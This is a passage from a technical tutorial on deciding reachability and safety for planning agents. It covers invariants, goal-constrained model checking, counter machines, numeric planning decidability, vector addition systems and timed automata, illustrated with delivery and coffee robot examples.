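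A threshold may also be unnecessary. The formula InLab → Open is true at the start, and no single action can make it false, because "enter" requires an open door and "close" requires the robot to be in the hall. The formula is therefore an inductive invariant, which the solver can confirm by checking one step from an arbitrary state. It can then serve as a certificate of safety. The hard part is finding such a formula, which PDR tries to do.

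Bounded search is good at finding counterexamples and invariants are good at ruling them out, so tools combine the two. *SMPT* (2023) checks reachability in Petri nets, a kind of model that counts tokens. It starts with up to 120 seconds of random walks and a quick algebraic test, and uses bounded model checking, PDR and other demanding methods only if these don't give an answer.

### Hazards that no plan passes through

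A counterexample to safety is a history that the robot could follow. Shrinah and Eder (2018), in *Goal-constrained planning domain model verification of safety properties*, object that a robot controlled by a planner carries out only plans that end in their goal. In their example, a microwave oven goes into an error state if someone starts it with the door open. A model checker reports [start] as a counterexample, but a planner with the goal of heating food would return [close door; start], which is harmless.

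Shrinah and Eder find the same problem in earlier work on a planner for a space mission. Engineers had used SPIN to check that every plan would contain five data-producing activities. SPIN returned a schedule that emptied the data buffer twice while it was already empty, then filled it with four blocks of data, leaving no room for the fifth. But the planner's goal was to schedule all five activities, so a sound planner would never have produced this schedule. They worry that designers who try to remove such counterexamples will restrict the model needlessly and may block actions that some plan needs.

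Their remedy is to verify the model together with a goal. Let p be the safety requirement and g the goal. The engineer adds the condition ¬g to every action, so that nothing can happen once the goal holds, and gives the model checker the claim

¬(F ¬p ∧ F g),

where F means "at some point". A counterexample must now violate the requirement and also reach the goal. If there is none, every history that reaches the goal is safe up to that point.

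Shrinah and Eder tried this on a planning benchmark about cave diving, in which a diver uses one tank of air for each swim and each photograph. The diver must never be underwater, away from the entrance, without a full tank in reach. With no goal, SPIN found a counterexample in which the diver swam in with a single tank and drowned. When the goal was to take a photograph, the diver took it and then drowned. When the goal was to take a photograph and return to the surface, but no rule ended the run once the goal was reached, the diver surfaced, went back in and drowned. With both the full goal and the stopping rule, SPIN found no counterexample, and neither did a planner they used as a second verifier.

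This verdict is much narrower than ordinary safety because it holds for only one initial state and one goal. Every new goal needs a new check, though Shrinah and Eder expect the list of goals to be short in many applications. The check also doesn't always save work. In a test model without errors, SPIN examined fewer states than in ordinary verification, but the planner examined more once the goal was over three steps away.

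The method can still raise false alarms by Shrinah and Eder's own definition. They count a counterexample as valid only if no part of it would achieve the goal by itself, which excludes pointless detours. The stopping rule removes only detours that come after the goal. Without its interlock, the laboratory robot could enter, close the door, open it again and then fetch the sample as planned. The checker would report this history, although no planner that avoids unnecessary actions would choose it.

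A more serious limitation is that the check always succeeds for hazards that permanently rule out the goal, however close the plans come to them. A drowned diver can't swim back, for example, so no history that includes drowning reaches the surface. The check therefore shows only that a completed plan contains no drowning. If the diver loses a tank halfway, or abandons the plan and starts another, only the ordinary verification with no goal covers what can happen next.

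## A delivery agent that counts fuel and parcels

A delivery robot has to track how much fuel it has and how many parcels it carries. If the model sets no upper limit on these numbers, it has infinitely many states, and a layered search may keep finding new ones forever. Reachability can still be decidable, because some methods handle infinitely many states at once. Whether one of them always gives an answer depends on what the robot's actions can do with the numbers.

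Putting an upper limit on every count makes the number of states finite again. A 50-litre tank measured in whole litres has 51 possible levels. But each added count multiplies the number of states, and a safety proof for up to 1,000 parcels does not cover 1,001.

### A program with two counters

A two-counter machine is a program with a finite list of labelled instructions and two counters, which hold whole numbers from zero upwards. Hofmann and colleagues use the standard definition, with two kinds of instruction:

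```
p:  x := x + 1; go to q
p:  if x > 0 then x := x − 1 and go to q, else go to r
```

The machine starts at a fixed instruction with both counters at zero, and stops if it reaches HALT. Marvin Minsky proved in the 1960s that no algorithm can decide, for every such machine, whether it ever stops. Two counters are enough for this result because one of them can store several numbers at once, as the exponents in 2^a · 3^b · 5^c. To add 1 to a, the machine doubles this counter. It removes units from the counter one at a time, adds two to the other counter for each, and then moves the total back, using the test for zero to detect when a counter is empty. Two counters can therefore simulate many, and a machine with enough counters can simulate any computer program.

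The following machine loads two parcels into a van and delivers them:

```
load1:  van := van + 1; go to load2
load2:  van := van + 1; go to check
check:  if van > 0 then van := van − 1 and go to drop, else go to HALT
drop:   delivered := delivered + 1; go to check
```

Hofmann and colleagues turn any such machine into an action theory. Each instruction becomes an action, two fluents hold the counters, and a fluent Next records which instruction comes next. For the delivery machine, with v for the parcels in the van and d for those delivered, the theory is:

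```
Next(i, S0) ≡ i = load1
v(S0) = 0
d(S0) = 0

Poss(i, s) ≡ Next(i, s)

v(do(a, s)) = n ≡ (a = load1 ∨ a = load2) ∧ n = v(s) + 1
                ∨ a = check ∧ v(s) > 0 ∧ n = v(s) − 1
                ∨ a = check ∧ v(s) = 0 ∧ n = 0
                ∨ a = drop ∧ n = v(s)

d(do(a, s)) = n ≡ a = drop ∧ n = d(s) + 1
                ∨ a ≠ drop ∧ n = d(s)

Next(i, do(a, s)) ≡ a = load1 ∧ i = load2
                  ∨ a = load2 ∧ i = check
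                  ∨ a = check ∧ v(s) > 0 ∧ i = drop
                  ∨ a = check ∧ v(s) = 0 ∧ i = halt
                  ∨ a = drop ∧ i = check

Halted(s) ≡ Next(halt, s)
```

Halted is reachable by [load1; load2; check; drop; check; drop; check], which leaves the van empty and two parcels delivered. Only one action is possible at each point, so the only difficulty is knowing how long to keep going.

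Suppose that "drop" leads back to "load1" instead of "check". Each round then loads two parcels and delivers one, so the van keeps filling and no state occurs twice. A search would never end, but a short argument shows that Halted is unreachable. The number of parcels in the van is never negative, so it is at least 1 after "load2", and "check" never finds the van empty. A person can find the invariant for this machine. But a method that always found either an invariant or a halting history would solve the halting problem for two-counter machines, so no such method exists. Hofmann and colleagues state this result as Theorem 2 for real-valued fluents, which they need to represent time, but their construction only adds 1, subtracts 1 and tests for zero.

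### Which uses of numbers are harmless

In 2002 Malte Helmert worked out which combinations of numeric goals, preconditions and effects leave planning decidable. The tutorial *Planning and Complexity* (Helmert, 2006) presents the classification, which covers all 432 combinations of six kinds of goal, six kinds of precondition and twelve kinds of effect.

| What actions do to numbers | Reachability is decidable exactly if |
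|---|---|
| nothing, or set them to constants | always |
| add positive constants | no goal uses a polynomial in several variables, and no precondition relates variables to each other |
| add and subtract constants | no goal uses a polynomial in several variables, and no precondition mentions a number |
| apply polynomials | neither goals nor preconditions mention a number |

The answers in the two middle rows stay the same if actions can also reset numbers to constants.

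If actions only set numbers to constants, each number takes finitely many values, so the world is finite. If numbers only grow, a precondition such as "at least 10 parcels delivered" is easy to handle. Once a number passes the largest constant in any precondition, further growth doesn't affect what the robot can do, so a few facts can replace the number in every precondition.

When numeric conditions appear only in the goal, Helmert's method counts cycles. The non-numeric facts alone give a finite number of states, and every plan is a path to the goal with some loops along the way. Suppose a northern round delivers three parcels, a southern round delivers five, and the goal is to deliver exactly 19. The planner has to solve 3a + 5b = 19 in whole numbers, and one solution is three northern rounds and two southern ones. The order of the rounds does not affect the total, but it could matter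 if there were numeric preconditions, because an empty van or tank might block a round.

Each undecidable class can express a problem that no algorithm solves. If actions can subtract and preconditions can compare a number with zero, the robot can run counter programs like the one above. If preconditions can compare two numbers, subtraction is unnecessary, because a counter can be the difference between two numbers that only grow. The counter is zero when the two numbers are equal.

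Polynomials in the goal make planning undecidable, even if no action has a numeric precondition. If all numbers start at zero, each has an action that adds 1 to it, and the goal is p(x₁, …, xₖ) = 0 for a polynomial p, then a plan exists exactly if the equation has a solution in non-negative integers. No algorithm can decide this for every polynomial. If the effects are polynomials, an action can append digits to a number, for example by changing a to 100a + 12. With the goal a = b, a plan then exists exactly if some sequence of paired words spells the same text on both sides. This is Post's correspondence problem, which is also undecidable.

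All these undecidable classes are still semi-decidable, so a planner loses only the guarantee of a "no".

### How few numbers are enough

Later work looked for smaller undecidable cases and larger decidable ones. *Planning over Integers* (Gnad, Helmert and colleagues, 2023) shows that two numbers and a single variable with finitely many values are enough for undecidability, even if each action changes only one number and compares numbers only with constants. The proof uses functions like the one in the Collatz conjecture, which halves even numbers and takes an odd n to 3n + 1. To apply this function to x = 7, the robot repeatedly subtracts 2 from x and adds 1 to a buffer, until x is 1 and the buffer is 3. The finite variable records that the remainder is 1, so the number was odd. The robot then adds 2 to x, adds 6 for each unit in the buffer as it empties it, and finally adds 1. The result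 is 1 + 2 + 18 + 1 = 22, which equals 3 × 7 + 1. John Conway proved in 1987 that for some function of this general kind, no algorithm can tell which starting numbers lead to 1 when the function is applied repeatedly.

Without the finite variable, the problem becomes decidable. *Simple Numeric Planning with Two Variables is Decidable* (Helal and Lakemeyer, 2025) treats the two numbers as a point in the plane. The model's conditions divide the plane into finitely many regions, and the same actions are possible everywhere within a region. The algorithm tracks the points where a plan can leave a region, which fall into regular sequences. Suppose a robot can load parcels only until its first delivery. After that delivery, it has one parcel delivered and n in the van, for any n ≥ 0. The algorithm stores all these states as one sequence. If the robot then delivers everything, the resulting states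 form another sequence, with n + 1 parcels delivered and an empty van. The search stops after finitely many sequences. The proof that it stops depends on the sequences meeting, but a finite variable would put them on separate copies of the plane, where they need not meet.

*Structurally Restricted Fragments of Numeric Planning* (Shleyfman, Gnad and Jonsson, 2023) traces the undecidability of such problems to conditions that lack an upper or a lower bound. If every action that changes a number also requires it to lie between two limits, planning is in PSPACE, as in a finite world. It is also in PSPACE if each number changes independently of everything else, even if other things depend on the numbers. A delivery robot usually meets neither condition, since driving needs fuel and refuelling needs the right location. *An Analysis of the Decidability and Complexity of Numeric Additive Planning*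 (2024) shows more generally that planning is decidable whenever one can compute how many times a solution must repeat each action.

Helmert's cycle counting needs less memory than it appears to. *I Always Told My Mom That Order Is Overrated* (Lauer, Zhang et al., 2026) proves that planning is PSPACE-complete when only the goal tests numeric variables, actions add or subtract constants, and the goal compares the variables with constants or with each other. Planning for a robot that only tallies its deliveries is therefore in the same complexity class as planning for one that doesn't count. The proof removes the loops from a plan and puts back only those that visit new states, which leaves a skeleton of at most exponential length to which all the remaining loops attach. The number of different loops that matter and the number of repetitions each needs are also at most exponential, so the counters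 fit in polynomial memory and the halving method from the finite world still works.

### Counters without a test for zero

The agent needs fuel to drive and a parcel to hand one over, but neither action requires that anything be absent. Helmert's classes do not separate conditions that require something to be present from those that require it to be absent, because a class that allows "fuel > 0" also allows "fuel = 0". Without the test for zero, reachability becomes decidable, even though actions can still reduce the amount of fuel and the number of parcels.

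Petri nets are the standard model of this kind. A Petri net has a finite set of places, which hold tokens, and a finite set of transitions. Each transition adds or removes a fixed number of tokens at each place, and it can fire whenever no place would drop below zero. A vector addition system is the same model with the token counts written as a list of numbers. A place that holds at most one token can represent a true-or-false fact.

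A ban on negative numbers is essential. Without it, the robot could keep a second number equal to minus the number of parcels in the van, and requiring this second number to be at least zero would test whether the van is empty. *Barely Decidable Fragments of Planning* (Dekker and Behnke, 2024) studies the corresponding kind of planning, in which no number may become negative.

Suppose the robot spends one unit of fuel to fetch two parcels from the depot. It then takes both to a customer, where it picks up one unit of fuel. The net has three places and two transitions:

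| Transition | Fuel | Van | Delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| load | −1 | +2 | 0 |
| deliver | +1 | −2 | +2 |

The robot starts at (1, 0, 0), with one unit of fuel and no parcels. It can only alternate between the two transitions, which leads to (0, 2, 0), (1, 0, 2), (0, 2, 2), (1, 0, 4) and so on.

Can it reach exactly (1, 0, 3)? A search through the states would never answer. But every reachable state satisfies

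2 · fuel + van = 2, and delivered is even.

The formula is true at the start and both transitions preserve it. The state (1, 0, 3) violates it because 3 is odd, so that state is unreachable.

Ernst Mayr proved in 1981 that an algorithm can answer every such question, and Rao Kosaraju gave another proof in 1982. Jérôme Leroux later found a method that is easier to describe. If a state is unreachable, some inductive invariant written in Presburger arithmetic proves it. Presburger arithmetic is the theory of whole numbers with addition and comparison but no multiplication of variables. An algorithm can check whether a given formula is such an invariant, so the method alternates between enumerating histories and checking formulas, and it always finds either a plan or a proof that the state is unreachable.

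This method gives no useful estimate of how long the answer will take. In 2019, Jérôme Leroux and Sylvain Schmitz proved an upper bound on the running time in terms of the Ackermann function. In 2021, Leroux proved that no algorithm can do substantially better in the worst case. Czerwiński and Orlikowski proved this independently the same year in *Reachability in Vector Addition Systems is Ackermann-complete*.

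The function grows faster than any fixed number of nested exponentials. In the version that Dekker and Behnke use, F₀(n) = n + 2, and each further function applies the previous one n times:

Fₖ(n) = Fₖ₋₁(Fₖ₋₁(… Fₖ₋₁(k) …)).

F₁ roughly doubles its input, F₂ grows like 2ⁿ, and F₃ grows like a tower of n twos, each the exponent of the one below. The Ackermann function is Fₙ(n), so each increase in n also switches to a faster-growing function. Its value is 3 for n = 1 and 11 for n = 2. For n = 3 it has about 7.6 million digits, and for n = 4 it exceeds a tower of twos whose height is itself a tower. A problem with this complexity is decidable, but the guarantee that the algorithm stops is of no practical use for the hardest inputs.

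The hard cases need many counters. *Reachability in Five-Dimensional Vector Addition Systems Is PSPACE-Complete* (2026) settles the five-counter case, and *Reachability in 3-VAS* (2026) proves PSPACE-hardness for three. With two counters, the problem is only known to lie between NP and PSPACE. These results are for systems without control states. If a finite set of control states is added, eight counters are enough for the worst-case running time to grow like F₃.

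Reachability remains decidable with some tests for zero. Guttenberg, Czerwiński and Lasota (2025), in *Reachability and Related Problems in Vector Addition Systems with Nested Zero Tests*, proved that the Ackermann bound still holds if the counters have a fixed order and a test of one counter must also test all those before it. This result does not cover two-counter machines, because they test each counter on its own. *Solving the Reachability Problem for Branching Vector Addition Systems* (2026) used invariants to prove that reachability is also decidable when a computation branches and the counters of two branches are added together. That problem had long been open.

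### At least three parcels

Delivering at least three parcels is an easier goal than reaching exactly (1, 0, 3). It is a coverability problem, which means deciding whether the system can reach a state with at least the given number of tokens at every place. Extra tokens never prevent a transition from firing, so whatever the robot can do with two units of fuel, it can also do with five.

Richard Karp and Raymond Miller used this fact in 1969 to decide coverability. Their construction grows a tree of states from the initial one, with a branch for each transition that can fire. Whenever a new state has at least as many tokens at every place as an earlier state on the same branch, and more at some places, the system can repeat the actions between the two states any number of times. The construction then writes ω, meaning "arbitrarily many", at the places that grew, and treats ω as larger than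 any number. A branch ends when a state repeats on it or no transition can fire.

In the delivery net, [load; deliver] leads from (1, 0, 0) to (1, 0, 2). Only the third number has grown, so the new entry is (1, 0, ω). Another "load" gives (0, 2, ω), another "deliver" gives (1, 0, ω) again, and the tree is complete. It has an entry with at least three deliveries, so the goal is reachable, and two rounds deliver four parcels. If the van can carry only two parcels, the hazard is a load of three or more. The tree's four different entries cover infinitely many states, and none has more than 2 in the second position, so the van is never overloaded.

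The tree does not answer the question about exactly three deliveries, because ω does not record that the number is always even.

The construction always ends. In any infinite sequence of equal-length lists of whole numbers, some list is at least as large in every position as an earlier one. A branch therefore can't continue forever without repeating a state or gaining another ω, and it can gain at most one ω per place.

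The tree's size can still grow like the Ackermann function in the worst case. In 1978, Charles Rackoff found a method that uses less memory, based on the length of the shortest history that covers a target. Once a place has enough tokens to last for the rest of the history, the search can ignore it and continue with fewer places. Repeating this step shows that the shortest history's length is at most doubly exponential in the size of the net. An algorithm can guess such a history one step at a time, keeping only the current state and a step count, which takes exponential memory. Richard Lipton had shown in 1976 that some nets require this much, so coverability is EXPSPACE-complete. *Coverability in VASS Revisited* (2023) improved Rackoff's bound on the length.

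Rackoff's argument does not work for exact targets because every surplus token must be removed before the end. The same distinction matters in planning. Dekker and Behnke found that planning with non-negative numbers is Ackermann-complete if goals may contain equations and EXPSPACE-complete otherwise.

Hazards are often "at least" conditions. Two robots in a one-lane tunnel are a hazard whether or not a third is waiting outside, and Lamport's buffer overflows as soon as it holds b + 1 messages, whatever the rest of the system is doing. Goals more often include upper limits, such as an empty van at the end of the day, no parcels left at the depot and no customer served twice. Whether the agent can deliver at least three parcels is a coverability question, but it stops being one if the van must also be empty.

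A coverability check handles hazards of the form "at least this many tokens", but an empty tank means at most zero units of fuel. If the tank holds at most 50 units, the engineer can add a place for its free room, which gains a token whenever the robot burns a unit of fuel and loses one whenever it takes on a unit. The hazard then becomes "at least 50 units of room". The same method can test any counter with an upper limit for zero. The van in the two-counter machine has no such limit, so no place can track its free room.

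## A coffee robot that has to keep time

A robot that makes coffee has to let it brew, and the result depends on how long it waits. The waiting time can be any non-negative real number, so no list can contain every history that consists of a single wait. Listing all histories in order of length therefore no longer works, even to confirm a "yes".

If time passed in fixed steps, the possible actions could be listed again, but Alur and Dill (1994), in *A theory of timed automata*, object that a fixed step limits how accurately a model can describe a physical system. Suppose a device must send ten signals one after another, strictly between the start and the end of a minute. With steps of a tenth of a minute, only nine moments are available, so a search would wrongly report that the device cannot do it. Any smaller step fails in the same way once the device has to send enough signals. Hofmann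 and colleagues therefore keep time continuous and restrict how an action theory can use it.

### Why the usual models of time fail

The most common way to add time to the situation calculus goes back to Javier Pinto and Raymond Reiter in the 1990s. Each action has an extra argument for the time it occurs, which is also the start time of the resulting situation. A theory can also have real-valued fluents, with or without these timestamps.

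A real-valued fluent can hold a whole number, so a theory that allows free arithmetic on such fluents can simulate a two-counter machine, and reachability is undecidable. For the delivery robot, an upper limit on every count made the number of states finite again. Reachability remains undecidable even if no real-valued fluent exceeds 2, because infinitely many real numbers fit between 0 and 2, and Theorem 3 of Hofmann and colleagues uses them to store a counter of any size. A fluent with the value 2^(1−u) represents the counter value u, so counter values of 0, 1, 2 and 3 are stored as 2, 1, 1/2 and 1/4. An action halves the fluent to add 1 to the counter, doubles it to subtract 1, and compares it with 2 to test for zero. When the delivery machine loads its two parcels, the fluent for the van goes from 2 to 1 and then to 1/2, and the deliveries take it back to 1 and then to 2.

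The theory in Theorem 4 has no numerical fluents. It keeps the timestamps, along with yes-or-no fluents that record when a process last started. If process x started at time 3 and the next action happens at time 3.5, x has been running for half a minute. Reachability is undecidable because an action's precondition can require the running times of two processes to add up to exactly 1. The proof relies on Béatrice Bérard and Catherine Dufourd's 2000 result about automata with four clocks and conditions of the form x + y = 1.

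Requiring the two running times to add up to 1 makes the robot divide by two, which is the operation that the encoding in Theorem 3 needs. Suppose y has been running for v minutes, with v less than 1, when x starts. After another d minutes, x has run for d minutes and y for v + d. These times add up to 1 only if d = (1 − v)/2, so the robot must wait for exactly half the time that y still needs to reach one minute.

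Hofmann and colleagues conclude that continuous time itself is harmless, and that the trouble comes from combining time values arithmetically.

### Clocks that run and restart

The solution comes from timed automata, which Alur and Dill introduced to verify real-time systems. A timed automaton has finitely many control states and finitely many clocks, which all advance at the same rate. A transition can require certain clock values and can reset clocks to zero. A timed automaton can therefore express, for example, that a channel delivers every message between three and five time units after receiving it.

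A clocked action theory applies the same restrictions to the situation calculus. The action wait(t) is possible for every t ≥ 0 and adds t to every clock, while all other actions take no time. Every clock starts at zero, and an action other than wait either resets it to zero or leaves it unchanged. Whether an action resets a clock cannot depend on any clock's value. Preconditions and successor state axioms can compare a clock with a whole number, but they cannot add clocks or compare them with each other.

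The restriction to whole numbers still allows fractional deadlines. Alur and Dill point out that one can multiply all the constants by a common denominator, so a limit of two and a half minutes becomes five half-minutes.

The coffee robot of Hofmann and colleagues has a pot and two mugs. Brewing and pouring take time, so each has one action that starts it and another that ends it. Every vessel p has a clock c_brew(p), which measures the time since brewing last started in it, and the clock c_glob measures the time since the beginning. If the time unit is a minute, the main axioms are:

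```
Poss(sBrew(p), s)   ≡ ¬Brew(p,s) ∧ ¬∃m Pour(p,m,s)
Poss(eBrew(p), s)   ≡ Brew(p,s) ∧ c_brew(p,s) ≥ 1
Poss(sPour(p,m), s) ≡ IsFull(p,s) ∧ ¬Brew(p,s) ∧ ¬∃p′,m′ Pour(p′,m′,s)
Poss(ePour(p,m), s) ≡ Pour(p,m,s)
Poss(wait(t), s)    ≡ t ≥ 0

IsFull(o, do(a,s)) ≡ a = eBrew(o) ∨ ∃p a = ePour(p,o) ∨ IsFull(o,s)

Strong(o, do(a,s)) ≡ (a = eBrew(o) ∧ c_brew(o,s) ≥ 2)
                   ∨ ∃p (a = ePour(p,o) ∧ Strong(p,s))
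                   ∨ Strong(o,s)

c_brew(p, do(a,s)) = y ≡ ∃t (a = wait(t) ∧ y = c_brew(p,s) + t)
                       ∨ (a = sBrew(p) ∧ y = 0)
                       ∨ (¬∃t a = wait(t) ∧ a ≠ sBrew(p) ∧ y = c_brew(p,s))
```

Brewing takes at least one minute, and after two minutes the coffee is strong. The fluents Brew and Pour are each true from the start of their activity to its end. At the beginning, nothing is full, strong, brewing or pouring.

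These axioms allow more than a real kitchen would. No action empties a vessel, so the pot never runs out, and a vessel that has held strong coffee counts as holding it forever. Pouring can take no time. The robot can also brew in several vessels at once, including the mugs, which matters for one of the plans below.

Regression still works for any single history. To check whether c_brew(Pot) ≥ 2 holds after wait(1.5), it checks whether c_brew(Pot) ≥ 0.5 held before. It continues back to an action that reset the clock or to the initial situation, where the clock is zero, and then only has to compare two numbers. Deciding reachability also requires reducing the infinitely many possible waits to a finite number.

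### How much more a clock can do

Researchers have studied many extensions of timed automata, and the results show how far the restrictions on clocks can be relaxed. Bouyer, Dufourd and colleagues investigated clocks that a transition can change in other ways than by resetting them to zero. Hofmann and colleagues collect their results and those of others:

| What the automaton can also do | Reachability |
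|---|---|
| compare a difference x − y with a constant | decidable |
| compare a sum x + y with a constant | undecidable |
| add 1 to a clock | decidable |
| add 1 to a clock and compare differences | undecidable |
| subtract 1 from a clock | undecidable |

Differences by themselves are harmless because they stay constant as time passes and change only at a reset. A sum grows as time passes, which made the halving above possible.

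For richer updates, the answer depends on whether conditions can compare differences. Bouyer and colleagues found this surprising, but the delivery robot's numbers behave the same way. Numbers that only grow are harmless until conditions can compare two of them, because their difference can then serve as a counter.

An automaton that can subtract from its clocks can use them as counters, even if it can't test the differences between clocks. Let clocks x and y hold the two counters. To decrease x, the automaton subtracts 1 from it. To increase x, it waits exactly one minute, measured by a third clock, and then subtracts 1 from y, so that only x has increased. The automaton can therefore run any two-counter program.

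### Regions

Suppose the robot is brewing coffee in both the pot and the first mug. In one situation, the pot's clock is at 0.3 and the mug's is at 0.7. In another, the values are swapped. Both clocks lie between 0 and 1 in both situations, so every comparison with a whole number gives the same result. But in the first situation, the robot can wait 0.3 minutes and finish the mug's coffee before the pot's is ready. In the second, the pot's coffee is always ready first.

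An abstraction must therefore record the order of the clocks' fractional parts, which determines which clock reaches its next whole number first, but it doesn't need their exact values. If the pot's clock is at 0.2 and the mug's at 0.9, the mug's coffee is also ready first, after 0.1 minutes instead of 0.3.

Let K be the largest constant in the theory or the query. Two assignments of values to the clocks belong to the same region if they meet three conditions:

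1. Each clock has the same whole part in both assignments, or is above K in both.
2. Each clock that is not above K is exactly at a whole number in both assignments or in neither.
3. The clocks that are not above K have the same order of fractional parts, including ties.

Once a clock exceeds K, its exact value no longer matters, because every comparison with a constant gives the same result until the clock is reset.

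Alur and Dill illustrate regions with two clocks, one compared with constants up to 2 and the other with constants up to 1. Each pair of clock values is a point in the plane, which is divided into 28 regions: 6 corner points, 14 open line segments and 8 open areas, such as the triangle 0 < x < y < 1. As time passes, the point moves diagonally upwards through the regions, and resetting a clock moves it onto an axis.

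Hofmann and colleagues call two situations equivalent if the same facts are true in both and their clock values lie in the same region. They prove that this relation is a time-abstract bisimulation, which means that equivalent situations have three properties. They satisfy the same formulas, as long as these compare clocks only with whole numbers up to K. If the robot does the same action in both, other than waiting, the resulting situations are also equivalent. For every wait in one situation, there is a wait in the other that leads to an equivalent situation. The bisimulation is called time-abstract because these two waits can differ in length.

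If two situations are equivalent, the robot can therefore do the same things from either one by adjusting its waits, so a search needs to continue from only one of them.

### The search through regions

The algorithm is the layered search from the finite world, but it searches over classes of equivalent situations instead of states. From each stored situation, it tries every action with every choice of objects, and a finite list of waits. It uses regression to check whether each action is possible, and it stores the resulting situation only if it isn't equivalent to one already stored.

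A second procedure produces the list of waits. Let μ be the largest fractional part among the clocks. If no clock is at a whole number, the procedure adds 1 − μ to the waiting time, which takes the leading clock to its next whole number. If some clock is at a whole number, the procedure adds (1 − μ)/2, which moves that clock off the whole number before any other clock reaches one. It repeats this until every clock is above K. With only the pot's clock at 0.3 and the mug's at 0.7, and K = 2, it finds nine waits:

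| Wait | Pot's clock | Mug's clock |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| 0.7 | 1 | 1.4 |
| 1 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| 1.3 | 1.6 | 2 |
| 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| 1.7 | 2 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 2.3 | 2.7 |

Any other wait leads to the same region as one of these. For example, waiting 0.6 minutes takes the clocks to 0.9 and 1.3, in the same region as 0.8 and 1.2.

An implementation of this procedure has to use ordinary fractional parts even for clocks above K. Hofmann and colleagues define the fractional part of such a clock as zero when they compare situations. If the procedure did the same, it would treat a mug's clock at 2.2 as a whole number. The pot's clock would then go from 1.8 to 1.9, 1.95 and so on without ever reaching 2, and the procedure would never stop.

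The method is sound and complete because of two lemmas. By Lemma 21, a class is reachable in the finite abstraction if and only if it contains an executable situation. The algorithm stores such a situation for each class it finds, so a "reachable" verdict comes with a plan that includes exact waiting times. Conversely, if some executable situation satisfies the query, the algorithm finds its class, and by Lemma 17 the situation stored for that class also satisfies the query.

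The algorithm terminates because there are only finitely many classes (Lemma 22) and every check it makes terminates. It checks preconditions by regression (Theorem 11) and tests whether two situations are equivalent (Lemma 24). Lemma 25 combines these results and shows that the algorithm returns the whole abstraction, so reachability for clocked theories is decidable.

Lemma 21 guarantees only that some situation in a reachable class is executable, because the class can also contain histories that are not. For example, the history [wait(3); eBrew(Mug2)] is not executable because it ends a brew that never started, but it leads to the same facts and clock values as the executable history [sBrew(Mug2); wait(3); eBrew(Mug2)]. In a 2024 version of the paper, Hofmann and colleagues stated the lemma for every situation in the class, which this example contradicts. They corrected it in the 2026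 version.

### Counting the regions

Alur and Dill prove that n clocks have at most

n! · 2ⁿ · ∏(2c + 2)

regions, where the product has one factor for each clock and c is the largest constant that the model compares with that clock. The factor 2c + 2 counts the positions of a single clock, which are the c + 1 whole numbers from 0 to c, the c gaps between them and everything above c. There are n! ways to order the fractional parts, and 2ⁿ allows for ties between neighbours in that order. If all clocks share one largest constant M, the bound becomes n! · 2ⁿ · (2M + 2)ⁿ, the form in which *Models and Analysis for Distributed Systems* gives it.

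The coffee robot has four clocks, one for each vessel and the global one, and the largest constant is 2. The bound is therefore

4! · 2⁴ · 6⁴ = 24 · 16 · 1,296 = 497,664.

This is far more than the actual number. In the example with two clocks, the bound is 192 and there are 28 regions. For the coffee robot, suppose that k of the four clocks lie strictly between whole numbers. Each of these is in one of two gaps, and each of the others is at 0, 1 or 2 or above 2. The fractional parts of the k clocks can be ordered, with ties, in 1, 1, 3, 13 or 75 ways for k = 0 to 4. Adding up the cases gives

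256 + 512 + 1,152 + 1,664 + 1,200 = 4,784 regions.

The robot's world also has 18 yes-or-no facts. Nine describe whether each of the three vessels is brewing, full or strong, and the other nine describe whether the robot is pouring, with one fact for each pair of vessels. Together with the regions, these facts allow about 1.25 billion classes. The robot can reach only a small part of them, because it never does two pours at the same time, a strong vessel is always full, and no brewing clock is ahead of the global clock.

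The number of regions grows exponentially with the number of clocks and with the number of digits in the constants. But each region has a short description, so a method that stores only a few regions at a time needs only polynomial memory, as in a finite world. Reachability for timed automata is PSPACE-complete, a result that also goes back to Alur and Dill. Adding clocks to a finite world therefore leaves the problem in the same complexity class as planning without them. The same argument works for a clocked action theory once someone has written out its facts and actions for every object.

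Hofmann and colleagues' algorithm stores every class it reaches, so it can need exponential memory. They use it to prove decidability, and their paper reports no running times. According to the handbook chapter *Model Checking Real-Time Systems*, regions are too fine-grained for practical use, and implementations group many of them into larger sets called zones.

### Three questions about coffee

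Hofmann and colleagues ask three questions about the robot:

```
φ1 = ∀o IsFull(o)
φ2 = ∀o (Strong(o) ≡ WantStrong(o))
φ3 = c_glob ≤ 1 ∧ Strong(Mug1)
```

WantStrong is true only of the first mug and never changes.

**All vessels full.** The robot can reach φ1 by brewing in the pot for one minute and filling both mugs:

```
[sBrew(Pot); wait(1); eBrew(Pot); sPour(Pot,Mug1); ePour(Pot,Mug1);
 sPour(Pot,Mug2); ePour(Pot,Mug2)]
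```

Every precondition holds. The pot is idle at the start, its clock is at 1 when the brew ends, and it is full and idle before each pour. This sequence is from the 2024 version. The authors' online copy of the 2026 paper misprints the second-to-last action as ePour(Pot,Mug2) instead of sPour(Pot,Mug2). With that misprint, the robot would have to stop pouring before it has started, which the precondition of ePour rules out.

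The slip is easy to overlook because the misprinted history still satisfies φ1. Only the condition Exec excludes it.

**Only the right mug strong.** The pot is a problem for φ2. The formula covers every vessel, so the pot must not contain strong coffee either, and strong coffee poured from the pot would leave the pot marked as strong. The plan that Hofmann and colleagues give avoids this by brewing the strong coffee directly in the mug:

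```
[sBrew(Pot); sBrew(Mug1); wait(1); eBrew(Pot); wait(2); eBrew(Mug1);
 sPour(Pot,Mug2); wait(1); ePour(Pot,Mug2)]
```

This sequence is executable as printed. The pot's coffee brews for one minute and stays weak, while the first mug's brews for three. The plan also fills the second mug, although φ2 doesn't require any particular vessel to be full. The three actions [sBrew(Mug1); wait(2); eBrew(Mug1)] are enough.

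Both plans require the robot to brew in a mug. If the engineer restricts brewing to the pot, φ2 becomes unreachable, because strong coffee can then come only from a pot of strong coffee. The robot could still fill both mugs correctly by brewing weak coffee, filling the second mug, brewing again for two minutes in the same pot and filling the first mug. Only the pot would violate the formula, so an operator who cares only about the mugs should leave the pot out of it.

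**Strong coffee within one minute.** No executable situation satisfies φ3. A vessel can come to hold strong coffee only through a brew of at least two minutes, or by receiving coffee from a vessel that already holds strong coffee. The global clock never restarts, so its value is always at least that of any brewing clock. It has therefore reached at least 2 by the time any vessel holds strong coffee.

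This means that no plan exists for a customer in a hurry. The same result proves safety if φ3 describes a hazard, such as a machine that labels coffee as strong too early. The proof covers waits of any real length and any number of actions. Here the global clock monitors a deadline.

### Programs that leave choices open

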